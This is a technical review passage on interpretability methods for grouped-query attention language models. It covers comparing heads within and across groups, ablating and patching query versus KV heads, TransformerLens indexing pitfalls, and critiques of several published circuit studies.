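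Basavaraj and Kumar come closest to comparing heads within and across groups in Qwen2.5, but their measurement has the same weakness. They computed the cosine similarity between a head's output and the value vector at the same position, using values from the head's own group and then from a neighbouring group. They subtracted from both results the head's average similarity to its own group's values at earlier positions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gave +0.24 for the head's own group and −0.19 for the neighbouring group, and the signs were the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The similarity across groups could be close to zero because the groups' coordinates are unrelated, and subtracting a positive baseline would then make it negative even if the vectors don't point in opposite directions. The measurement confirms that a head's output resembles the values it was made from, but it doesn't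 show whether heads in a group attend to the same tokens.

*ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the processing of long prompts by skipping blocks of tokens that receive little attention. It finds these blocks by computing attention for a few "proxy" heads instead of all heads, which relies on heads having similar attention patterns. Wang, He and colleagues first tested this similarity on pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most and added up the other head's attention to those tokens. On prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the overlap was high in every layer except the first, and it remained substantial after they removed the sink tokens. The heads differed mainly in how widely they spread their attention. However, 1,024 tokens are about an eighth of such a prompt, so two heads can overlap strongly and still prefer different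 tokens within that eighth.

For Llama, one proxy could stand in for all 32 heads of a layer. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the model averaged 90.18 with one proxy and 89.46 with full attention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M needed about four proxies, and averaged 87.30 with four and 87.92 with full attention. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models may come from Qwen's large groups of seven query heads per key. Four was the highest number of proxies they tried, and it equals the number of KV heads in each layer of Qwen, or one proxy per group.

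The number of proxies each model needs is only weak evidence that groups attend to different tokens in Qwen but not in Llama. A proxy's query is an average of several queries, and its key is an average of several keys. Within one group the keys are identical, so the proxy's score for each token is exactly the average of the group's scores. A single proxy for all four groups of Qwen combines each group's average query with each group's key. Of these 16 combinations, 12 pair a query from one group with a key from another, which the model never does. These cross-group terms could make the estimate inaccurate even if all heads attended to the same tokens. In Llama, 56 of the 64 combinations are cross-group, and one proxy still worked.

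*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well the vectors of one head predict those of another. The researchers collected queries, keys and values for about 30,000 tokens of web text, fitted linear regressions between heads, and calculated R², the share of variance that the prediction explains. In Llama-3.1 8B, the median R² for predicting one head's keys from another's was 0.57. With the five best predictors for each head, the mean R² was 0.76. Before training, R² for single predictors was below 0.05, so training produces the relationship. Across training checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2-7B, the best predictors of a head shifted from heads in other layers to heads in the same layer.

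Regression is a better tool here than cosine similarity because the fitted matrix can translate between the coordinates of different groups. For keys, the comparison only makes sense between groups, since heads within a group share the same key. If one group's keys were an exact linear function of another's, a query head could switch groups and keep its attention pattern, given a matching change to its query matrix. At an R² of 0.76, this holds only roughly, and the unexplained variance, about a quarter of the total, may matter for attention. The study also found that value projections overlap far less than key projections. Reconstructing half of Llama's keys from other heads lowered average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.97 points, compared with 4.30 for half of the values. Groups may therefore differ more in the information their heads copy than in what those heads can search for.

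Predictable keys do not make patterns similar, because each head still has its own queries. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) compared whole heads using a measure that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and found a head diversity of 94% in an MHA model with 2.5 billion parameters. At that level, few heads can be duplicates. This was a different model, so the result does not contradict the others, but it suggests that heads can share much of the information in their keys and still use it differently.

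None of these studies compares attention patterns within groups with patterns between groups in Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, and no other published study appears to do so.

### How to compare patterns within and between groups

Such a comparison would not be difficult to run. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) has a suitable measure. It turns each head's attention matrix into one long vector, takes the cosine similarity of two such vectors, and averages the result over many prompts:

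$$S_{hh'} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(\mathrm{vec}\,A^h(p),\ \mathrm{vec}\,A^{h'}(p)\big)$$

Since attention patterns do not depend on a group's coordinates, this comparison also works across groups. The quantity of interest is the average of S over pairs of heads in the same group minus its average over pairs in different groups. A layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 30 same-group pairs and 36 cross-group pairs, while a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 48 and 448.

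Within-group and between-group pairs of heads should come from the same layer. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) measured how similar each head's queries stay from one position to the next in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Heads in the same layer had very similar values, but the layer averages differed considerably. If the between-group pairs came from different layers, differences between layers could be mistaken for differences between groups.

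The first token should be removed from every pattern and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. At positions where a head puts 99% of its attention on the first token, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 100, so it is better to drop those positions or give them less weight. The earliest positions should also be dropped, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few earlier tokens to attend to, which makes all heads look alike there. Starting from the ninth token, as Basavaraj and Kumar did in their sink measurement, would avoid most of this problem.

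A significance test must account for each head appearing in many pairs. A simple test for Qwen2.5-1.5B uses the 462 ways to divide its 12 query heads into two sets of six, one of which is the model's real division. If the real division gives a larger difference than the other 461 in a given layer, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.2%. A further control could replace each head's queries with its queries from an unrelated prompt at the same positions. Any similarity that remains comes from the keys and from fixed tendencies of the heads, such as attending to nearby tokens, and not from how the queries depend on the current text.

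Outputs have to be compared separately, using the cosine similarity of the vectors that the heads add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5, subtracting each head's average output before the comparison removes the constant contribution of the value bias. If heads in a group have similar patterns but dissimilar outputs, that would suggest they attend to the same positions but pass on different information. If both are similar, the case for treating the group as one unit is stronger.

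### Averages can invent a pattern

Some researchers avoid the question by combining a group's attention patterns into one. Work on KV cache compression has a practical reason to do this. As *PeekKV* (2026) points out, deleting a cached token saves memory only if no query head in the group needs it, so a compression method has to decide for the whole group. *ThinKV* (2025) merges the scores of a group's query heads into one set of weights. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) sorts heads into those that retrieve distant tokens and those that need only recent ones. It gives all query heads in a group the same label, which keeps the cache simple but is not evidence that the heads behave alike.

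Merging can be seriously misleading for interpretability. For example, two query heads in a group might attend to three tokens, A, B and C. Head 0 attends mostly to A and head 1 mostly to C, while B comes second for both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Head 1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Average of the patterns | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Pattern of the average query | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
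| Larger weight for each token, rescaled | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The average pattern peaks at B, although neither head attends most to B. Averaging the queries first raises B's weight to 0.68, more than either head gives it. This method averages the scores, so after the softmax a token gets a high weight only if neither head gives it a very low one. Taking the larger of the two weights for each token instead puts B last. Depending on which of these rows a reader saw, they could describe the group as attending to B or as largely avoiding it.

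*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) found that attention looked similar from layer to layer overall, but less similar when individual heads were compared one to one.

Averaging a group's attention patterns can also hide a specialised head. The induction score is a sum of attention weights, so the score of the average pattern equals the average of the heads' scores. If one head in a Qwen2.5-1.5B group scores 0.90 and the other five score 0.02, the group scores 0.17. A researcher using a threshold of 0.3 would conclude that the group has no induction head.

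## Ablating and patching one query head or a whole group

Researchers use ablation and activation patching to test whether a model's output depends on a particular attention head, since the head's attention pattern does not show this. In a GQA model, the result depends on where they intervene, because some interventions affect one query head and others affect the whole group.

### Where to intervene

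The table lists five points where a researcher can intervene, in the order the model computes them. The last two columns give the number of query heads each edit affects.

| Point | What an edit at one position changes | Effect of zeros at every position | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One head's scores from that position | The head attends equally to all tokens | 1 | 1 |
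| Key | The whole group's scores for that token | The whole group attends equally to all tokens | 6 | 4 |
| Attention pattern | One head's weights from that position | The head is silent | 1 | 1 |
| Value | What the whole group copies from that token | The whole group is silent | 6 | 4 |
| Head output z | What one head writes at that position | The head is silent | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing one KV head's values in Qwen2.5-1.5B thus silences 6 of the layer's 12 query heads, while zeroing one z silences only one.

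A head still produces output when its query is zeroed. All its scores become zero, the softmax gives them equal weights, and the head outputs the plain average of the values. If the head had put nearly all its attention on the first token, it would now mix in values from the whole prompt. Zeroing the weights $W_Q^h$ instead has a different effect in Qwen2.5, because the query bias remains and can still give some keys higher scores than others.

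Editing a key changes its dot products with the queries of every head in the group, while editing a query affects only one head. *QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for pruning weights from trained models, therefore rates each key weight using the whole group's queries.

Zeroing a single token's key does not hide the token, because its score becomes zero, which may be higher than before. If a head scores all other tokens at −4, the token with the zeroed key receives about 55 times as much attention as each of them. To hide a token from one head, a researcher can set that head's score for the token to minus infinity before the softmax. Each query head has its own scores, so this does not affect the rest of the group.

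Zeroing a token's value removes the token's content from each head's output in proportion to the attention that head gave the token. In the earlier two-head example, zeroing A's value removes most of head 0's output but little of head 1's.

The head output z is the last point at which each query head has a separate vector. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ablates single heads there. Replacing the outputs of all the query heads in a group at z removes the whole group. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of compressed KV caches, does this in models with 16 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so each knockout replaces four vectors of 128 numbers each. In a variant with a single KV head, one knockout replaces all 16 outputs, which is everything the layer's attention contributes at that position.

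Changing a value can also affect more positions than changing a single head's z. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each value, so a new value at the fifth token of a 20-token prompt can change those heads' outputs at 16 positions, or 96 head outputs in total. A new z at the fifth token directly changes only one head output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ablates heads at every position but patches them only at the last, so its ablation and patching scores for the same head measure different things.

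For zeros, it makes no difference whether a researcher edits a group's shared values at every position or the outputs of all its query heads. For patching it does. Marking activations from the other prompt with a prime, the two patches give head h the outputs

$$\text{value patch: } \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, v_j^{\prime g} \qquad\qquad \text{output patch: } \sum_j A_{ij}^{\prime h}\, v_j^{\prime g}$$

The value patch keeps the current attention pattern, while the output patch also brings in the pattern from the other prompt. Suppose a head always attends to the name that occurs only once and copies it. On "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", it attends to the second word and copies "Mary". The other prompt swaps the first two names, so the head attends to the fourth word and again copies "Mary". Patching the output z therefore changes nothing. Patching the values makes the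 head copy "John", because it still attends to the second word. In a GQA model, the value patch also changes the values for the other query heads in the group.

### Head indices in TransformerLens

TransformerLens lets researchers read and edit activations through named access points called hooks. According to the documentation page *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, the library keeps one entry per KV head for keys and values, and repeats them for each query head only when it computes the scores and head outputs. By default, therefore, an index on the key and value hooks refers to a KV head, while an index on the pattern and z hooks refers to a query head.

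The weight matrices follow a third convention. `W_K` and `W_V` contain the repeated copies, one per query head. The same index can thus refer to different objects within one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Object in TransformerLens | Length of head axis | Index 7 refers to | Query heads that an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, pattern and z hooks | 32 | Query head 7 | 7 |
| Key and value hooks | 8 | KV head 7 | 28 to 31 |
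| `W_K` and `W_V` | 32 | A copy of KV head 1's matrix | None, if edited in place |

A researcher who tries to zero the value of query head 7 by using index 7 on the value hook will instead zero the value shared by query heads 28 to 31. Head 7 is unaffected because it reads from KV head 1. Index 8 would raise an error, but indices 0 to 7 do not, even though only index 0 selects a group that contains the query head of the same number.

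In-place edits to the weights fail in the opposite way, by having no effect on the model. The library recreates the repeated matrices on every read, so zeroing entry 7 of `W_V` changes only a temporary copy. A researcher could easily mistake the unchanged output for evidence that the head doesn't matter.

*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) reproduces the April 2026 version of the code, in which a comment labels the third axis of the key and value hooks "head_index", although by default that axis has one entry per KV head. With an optional setting turned on, the code computes a separate key and value for each query head, so index 7 means query head 7 on every hook.

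The simplest precaution is to print the shape of the activation before editing it. A more thorough check is to zero one entry, compare z for all 32 query heads with the original run, and list the heads that changed.

### Mistral-7B: heads that single-head patching understates

Patching at z solves the indexing problem but can still understate a head's importance. The clearest example is in *A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024), which studies how Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models solve a small logic problem. Mistral-7B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, like Llama 3.1 8B.

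Each problem has two rules, three facts and a question. For example, the rules could be that A or B implies C and that D implies E, and the facts that A and D are true and B is false. If the question asks for the truth value of C, the first token of the answer should be "A", because the model, after a few worked examples, answers with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact. If the question asks about E instead, the proof should begin with "D". To choose the first token, the model has to find the relevant rule and then the fact that satisfies it.

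Hong and colleagues took a head's output from a prompt that asked about the other conclusion and patched it into the original run. They measured Δ, the logit of the altered prompt's answer minus the logit of the original answer, and rescaled it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}{\Delta_{\text{altered}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the other answer. If Δ were −4 on the original prompt, +4 on the altered prompt and −2 after patching, the score would be 0.25. In most experiments, the score was averaged over 60 samples.

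Hong and colleagues warned that patching one head in Mistral might have little effect, because other heads in its group may do similar work and outweigh it. They therefore repeated the experiment, patching all four query heads of a group at once. Patched together, heads 24 to 27 of layer 9, which read from KV head 6, had a high score. Heads 25 and 26 had scored somewhat positively when patched alone and attended mostly to the rule needed for the question, so the researchers added these two to the circuit and left out 24 and 27.

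The softmax is one reason why the effect of ablating several heads together can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that a later head would score the correct token and its only rival at 0, but two earlier heads each add 3 to the correct token's score. With both contributions, the later head puts 99.8% of its attention on the correct token. Removing either one lowers this to 95.3%, a drop of less than 5 percentage points, while removing both lowers it to 50%, a drop of almost 50 points.

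This kind of redundancy does not require shared keys or values. In GPT-2 small, every head has its own keys and values, yet other heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Patching four heads also changes more of the model than patching one, so patching any four should have a somewhat larger effect. Hong and colleagues compared groups with single heads, but not with sets of four heads from different groups. Their result shows that single-head patching missed two useful heads, but it does not show that sharing a KV head made them redundant.

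They also tested whether the circuit was sufficient. They fixed all attention heads outside it to their activations from the other prompt and let the circuit heads run normally. The model recovered 98% of its usual logit difference. Without the five rule-locating heads, this figure fell to −102%, about the same as with no circuit heads. But these five include three heads from layers 12 and 14, so the test does not isolate the contribution of heads 25 and 26.

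The finished circuit gives a further hint that groups matter. Its 14 heads form seven pairs, each within a single layer. In four of these pairs, both heads read from the same KV head, whereas only about one in ten random pairs would. Excluding the layer 9 pair, which group patching helped to find, the count is three out of six. In all four cases, however, the other two heads in the group are not in the circuit. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from so few pairs in one model on one task.

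Hong and colleagues also patched the keys directly. They swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and patched the keys at the rules' positions. Patching a key misleads every head that uses it to find the relevant rule. Loss increased most when they patched the three KV heads that serve the rule-locating heads already in the circuit. Patching KV head 5 of layer 15 also had a noticeable effect, although none of its four query heads had stood out in the earlier patching. These query heads also located the rule, but less accurately. Patching a shared key can therefore reveal a group of heads that look unimportant individually, but identifying which heads are responsible takes a further test.

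### What a value patch did to the other head in Gemma-2-9B

Gemma-2-9B has 16 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, so each KV head serves two query heads. Hong and colleagues found that patching the values of head 6 in layer 23 strongly changed the answer, while patching its queries or keys did not. They concluded that the head attends to the same place in both prompts and moves information from the queried variable to the position before the answer.

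But query head 6 shares its values with query head 7. If the patch changes the shared value at position j by $\Delta v_j$, the two heads together change what the layer writes at position i by

$$A_{ij}^{6}\,\Delta v_j\, W_O^{6} + A_{ij}^{7}\,\Delta v_j\, W_O^{7}$$

Head 6 gave about half of its attention within the problem to the queried variable. If head 7 gave that position 5%, its output would change by only a tenth as much as head 6's. If head 7 also gave it half, the score would reflect both heads.

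Hong and colleagues note that pairs of heads in this model share keys and values, but they do not report what the value patch did to head 7 of layer 23. Patching a shared value would give both heads of a pair the same score, but they report strong value effects for head 7 in layer 20, head 6 in layer 23 and head 15 in layer 24, and for none of the heads that share values with them. Index 15 also cannot refer to a KV head, because each layer has only eight. This suggests that they patched a separate copy of the values for each query head, which would have left head 7 of layer 23 unchanged. Alternatively, they may have patched the shared values and then named the head whose attention pattern fitted the explanation.

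Hong and colleagues use KV-head indices in their key-patching experiments, so the label (23,6) refers to KV head 6 there but to query head 6 in the value experiment. KV head 6 serves query heads 12 and 13. They match its key with query head 12 when they swap the rules and with query head 13 when they change the facts. Either match could be right, but the key patch alone cannot distinguish the two heads.

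A follow-up could settle the question about head 7 by patching the shared value while holding head 7's z at its original level. If the score stays the same, head 6 accounts for the effect.

### Patching each query head's output

Wessel avoided this ambiguity by patching z for individual query heads in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Each prompt contained three-token examples that followed either the ABA rule, where the third token repeats the first, or the ABB rule, where it repeats the second. The model then had to complete a new pair of tokens. Without the examples, the pair doesn't determine which rule applies.

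Wessel ran the models on prompts with ten examples, then copied the outputs of selected heads at the final position into runs on prompts with no examples. In Gemma, she patched 16 of 208 heads. Seven were "symbolic induction" heads, which apply the rule in the abstract, and nine were retrieval heads, which fetch the actual token. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%. The table gives percent accuracy for all three models, with 200 prompts per rule.

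| Model | Rule | No patch | Circuit heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ABA | 1.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ABB | 7.5 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ABA | 2.5 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ABB | 1.0 | 84.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | ABA | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | ABB | 2.5 | 85.0 | 3.5 |

For the random control, Wessel patched the same number of heads from outside the circuit at the same position. She also checked that the patches carried a rule and not just a particular token. Given the same two-token prompt, Gemma repeated the first token after a patch from an ABA prompt and the second after a patch from an ABB prompt. When she patched only the induction heads, using examples with entirely different tokens, Gemma still reached 23% on ABA, compared with 31% for matching tokens. In Llama, different tokens worked as well as matching ones.

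The retrieval heads are weaker evidence, because the ten-example prompt ended with the same pair of tokens and these heads may simply have copied the answer from it. Patching them alone brought Gemma to 17.5% on ABA and Llama to 48%. The full patch did considerably better in both models, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Patching z also gives each query head in a group its own score. In layer 14 of Gemma, query heads 0 and 1 read from the same KV head and both belong to the induction stage. With ten examples, patching head 0 shifted the logit difference by 9.0 on average, compared with 2.7 for head 1. Patching their shared values would have given a single score for both heads.

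Wessel can patch each query head independently because she patches z, which is separate for every query head in any GQA model. She credits the copied key and value weights in TransformerLens, but her patches do not depend on those copies. Under the default settings, a patch at the value hook changes the whole group despite the copies.

Her method still has the problem that Hong and colleagues found in Mistral. She selected heads by patching them one at a time, so two heads that can replace each other might both have scored too low to be included. Patching all the query heads in each group together at z would test for this without changing any keys or values.

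### Which tensor was zeroed in *Thinking Sparks!*?

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active during further training in reasoning. One of their models was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has the same head layout as Qwen2.5-1.5B. To test whether the heads mattered, they set about five of them to zero and ran the model on mathematics and science benchmarks.

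The paper's table captions describe setting the "value" of five heads to zero. The appendix defines this value as the vector that one head writes into the residual stream, so zeroing it has the same effect as zeroing that head's z, and only five query heads are silenced. Zeroing the value vectors for these heads, which are in five different groups, would have silenced 30 of the model's 336 query heads. The head labels also fit the appendix's definition, since the model has only two KV heads per layer and a label such as L21H10 cannot refer to one of them.

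The scores are harder to interpret. Without ablation, the model scored 38.5 on AMC, a set of competition problems. Zeroing heads from the reasoning circuit lowered this to 35.6, and zeroing heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it to 34.2. Zeroing heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, lowered it to 3.42. Zeroing heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning lowered AMC to 0.05 and MATH, another set of problems, from 56.0 to 0.10. For this last experiment, Park and colleagues mention about ten heads in the text but about five in the table caption.

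A model that fails on almost everything may have lost something more basic than reasoning. The heads from fine-tuning were concentrated in the middle and late layers. The published tables don't compare them with random heads from those layers, so it is unclear how much damage zeroing any five or ten heads there would do.

Setting a head's output to zero may add to the damage. Park and colleagues split a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation. In Qwen2.5, the average includes a constant contribution from the shared value bias, and later layers may depend on it.

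In a pilot on a distilled version of the model, Park and colleagues tried replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Doing this to five reasoning heads or five base-model heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50 in both cases. They chose zeros instead because averages separated the two sets poorly and suitable averages are hard to compute for open-ended problems. They therefore treat a large drop as evidence that the model needs the heads, but only in the sense that it fails when they are removed completely. The pilot could also mean that the two sets of heads are about equally important.

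### Matching the controls

A random control should silence as many query heads as the intervention it is compared with. Zeroing one KV head's values silences six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the control should silence six random query heads rather than one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it should silence four. Comparisons between Qwen2.5 and Pythia, an MHA model family, also require matching the number of query heads silenced.

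The control heads should also come from the same layer, because a change in an early layer passes through many later computations, while a change near the end acts almost directly on the logits. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small MHA models resolve ambiguous words, pairs each ablated head with a head from the same layer that scored lower on disambiguation. It ablates a head by setting its query and key weights to zero, which affects only that head in an MHA model. In a GQA model, zeroing the key weights would affect the whole group, so the control would also have to affect a whole group.

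Wessel matched the number of heads in her control but does not mention matching their layers. Her leading induction and retrieval heads in Gemma are all in the last 14 of 26 layers, while nearly half of the heads drawn at random from the whole model would come from the first 12. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the difference, although matching the layers is unlikely to eliminate a gap of 56% to 0.5%.

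A whole group in Llama has many suitable controls, since the 28 other query heads in the layer form 20,475 sets of four, including the 7 other groups. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only set of six that does not overlap with the tested group is the other group, so pairs of heads are more practical. A researcher can ablate every pair in a layer at z and compare the pairs that share a KV head with those that do not.

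The effect of ablating a group should be reported next to the effects of ablating its members one at a time. If E stands for the drop in the logit difference, the quantity of interest is

$$I_g = E(g) - \sum_{h \in g} E(h)$$

The heads of a layer work in parallel, so any nonzero $I_g$ arises in later computations. A positive value suggests that the heads can replace one another, as in the softmax example. A negative value can arise when the model needs several heads at once, so that losing any one of them causes most of the damage. When the effect is measured as a drop in accuracy, $I_g$ can also be negative because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

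A positive $I_g$ does not show that the shared keys and values are responsible, because heads with separate keys can also replace one another. Showing that would require $I_g$ to be larger for real groups than for sets of the same size that mix heads from different groups in the same layer. The basic measurements take little compute, since ablating every query head and every group once requires 336 + 56 = 392 runs per prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1,024 + 256 = 1,280 in Llama 3.1 8B.

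## Do grouped-query models have more concentrated circuits?

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models (MHA) with three Qwen2.5 models (GQA) and concluded that circuits in the GQA models are much more concentrated. If he is right, GQA makes interpretability easier, because a circuit of one or two heads takes far less work to study than a circuit of fifty. He suggests that researchers consider this when choosing which models to study and which designs to encourage. However, his main measure counts ablations, and one ablation probably silences six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia.

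### Three tasks in six models

The Pythia models have 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. Venkatesh tested them on indirect object identification, induction and factual recall. For factual recall he used 493 prompts from ten domains, such as "The capital of France is", each with a single-token answer. He counted how many ablations it took to reduce a model's performance on each task by 80%. A low count suggests that the task depends on few heads.

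| Task | Pythia (MHA) | Qwen2.5 (GQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 and 28 in two models | 2 to 6 |
| Factual recall, facts shared by the models | 50 to 135 | 1 |

He attributes the difference to the shared KV head, which he regards as a bottleneck. Any behaviour that relies on a group's query heads also relies on their shared KV head, whereas in Pythia a task can spread over many independent heads. On this account, the concentration is an accidental benefit of a design meant to make models cheaper to run.

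Venkatesh also argues that, within the Qwen2.5 family, factual recall abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck above a critical model size. This would require the smallest model to be less concentrated than the larger ones, but his text and tables are inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving eight ablations in one place and one in another. Only eight would fit the claim. Three model sizes are also too few to tell a threshold from a steady trend.

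### What one ablation removes

In his appendix, Venkatesh explains that ablating one KV head in Qwen2.5 also ablates the whole group of query heads that share it. He takes this as a sign of how GQA concentrates damage, but it also means the two columns of results use different units. The table shows how much of each model a single ablation disables if it removes one head in Pythia and one KV head in Qwen2.5.

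| Model | Query heads silenced | Share of the layer's heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 of 144 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 of 384 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 of 1,024 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 of 336 | 50% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 of 336 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 784 | 25% | 0.9% |

One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B thus removes half of a layer's attention heads, while one in Pythia-1.4B removes one head of sixteen.

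The top heads for the indirect-object task suggest that this is what happened. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all read from KV head 1. The top five also share a single KV head in Qwen2.5-7B (heads 1 to 5 of layer 0) and in Qwen2.5-0.5B (heads 0 to 4 of layer 23). Pythia-1.4B's top five heads, by contrast, are in five different layers.

The order of the heads also suggests that the Qwen heads had tied scores. The Pythia lists are not in numerical order, so they appear to rank heads by their effect. In all three Qwen models, the ranking runs upwards through consecutive head numbers. A head's number within its group has no meaning, so five heads with different scores would fall into ascending order by chance only once in 120 cases, and the chance of this happening in all three models is about one in 1.7 million. It is much more likely that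 the code silenced the whole group whichever head it selected, so all the heads received the same score and the software listed them by number. The list for Qwen2.5-7B leaves out head 0, which is in the same group, so the tie there may not have been exact.

Heads in the same group do not generally have equal effects when researchers intervene on each one separately. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, patched the outputs of individual heads in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 16 query heads and 2 KV heads per layer. On a task that asks which of two numbers is larger, heads 5, 7, 0 and 4 of layer 24, which all read from the same KV head, scored 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03.

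Venkatesh identifies the ablated unit more clearly for some tasks than for others. For indirect object identification, the appendix describes ablating a KV head. For factual recall, the text also names a KV head, but the table gives a query-head number. For induction, it is unclear whether the ablation silenced one query head or a group. The heat maps show attention weights, which belong to individual query heads, but this doesn't establish which unit was ablated.

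Converting the Qwen2.5 results into query heads changes the comparison. On indirect object identification, one ablation becomes six or seven query heads, more than the two to five required in Pythia. For induction, if the ablated unit was also the KV head, two to six ablations become 12 to 42 query heads, a range that includes Pythia's 22 and 28. Only factual recall still shows a clear difference, with six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and 50 to 135 in Pythia.

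The converted figures are upper limits, because one or two query heads may produce a group's whole effect. In the Mistral-7B circuit for logic problems, for example, no group contributed more than two of its four heads. Qwen2.5's circuits could therefore still be more concentrated than Pythia's on all three tasks, but ablating whole groups cannot show this.

Removing a whole group gives Qwen2.5 a second disadvantage. If two heads in a group can replace each other, ablating their shared KV head removes both at once. In Pythia, the second head would keep working until it was ablated too, which raises the number of ablations needed.

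The bottleneck explanation is partly true by design, because ablating a KV head disables its whole group of query heads in any GQA model, even one with random weights. To show that training has concentrated a task in that group, Venkatesh would need to compare its six query heads with six others from the same layer and find that they matter more. His ranking suggests that KV head 1 matters more than KV head 0 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, since none of KV head 0's query heads are among the top five, but a layer with two groups allows only one such comparison.

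### Damage at layer 0

The factual recall result holds up best after the change of units, but the damage may not be specific to recall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for factual recall is head 6 of layer 0, which is also the most important head for indirect object identification. The two tasks have little in common. A head in layer 0 could help identify the indirect object by detecting that "John" occurs twice, and Wang and colleagues found a head that does this in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Detecting a repeated name would not help a model complete "The capital of France is".

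Venkatesh notes that the top heads for indirect object identification and induction differ in all six models. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because the heat maps for indirect object identification show the damage from ablation, while those for induction show where heads attend. Induction heads also typically need information written by a head in an earlier layer, so a head in layer 0 is unlikely to score highly on induction even if every task depends on it.

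Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how easily an ablation can look specific to a task when it is not. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, addition and science questions, from five models of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The circuits consisted of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They then measured how much accuracy on task A fell when they ablated its own circuit, and how much it fell on average when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks:

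$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. Ablating a task's own circuit was hardly worse than ablating an unrelated one, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. If KV head 1 of layer 0 is the whole circuit for both the names task and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap between these two tasks is exactly zero.

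The circuits that Li and Subramani studied were larger than one KV head, and much of the overlap between them came from feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and 3 were attention heads. One of these heads gave the beginning-of-text token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. The other two attended to the relevant tokens in every task. This small case study shows that a head can be necessary for many tasks without doing anything specific to any one of them.

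Other experiments suggest that removing early attention is especially harmful. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examined Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with a second mechanism for processing sequences. Removing attention from the first third of its layers lowered its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 0.568 to 0.278, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Removing it from the last third did much less harm. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) likewise found that information from previous tokens matters far more in the bottom layers. Skipping attention in the top layers often changed little, except on arithmetic exercises, where performance fell to chance. Both studies removed much more attention than a single KV head provides, so they make general damage plausible in Qwen2.5 but don't demonstrate it.

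Pythia may also be less exposed to such damage for a reason unrelated to sharing keys and values. In a Pythia layer, the attention heads and the feed-forward block read the same input. In a Qwen2.5 layer, the feed-forward block reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it. Silencing half the heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore disturbs the feed-forward block in that same layer, while in Pythia the disturbance reaches only later layers.

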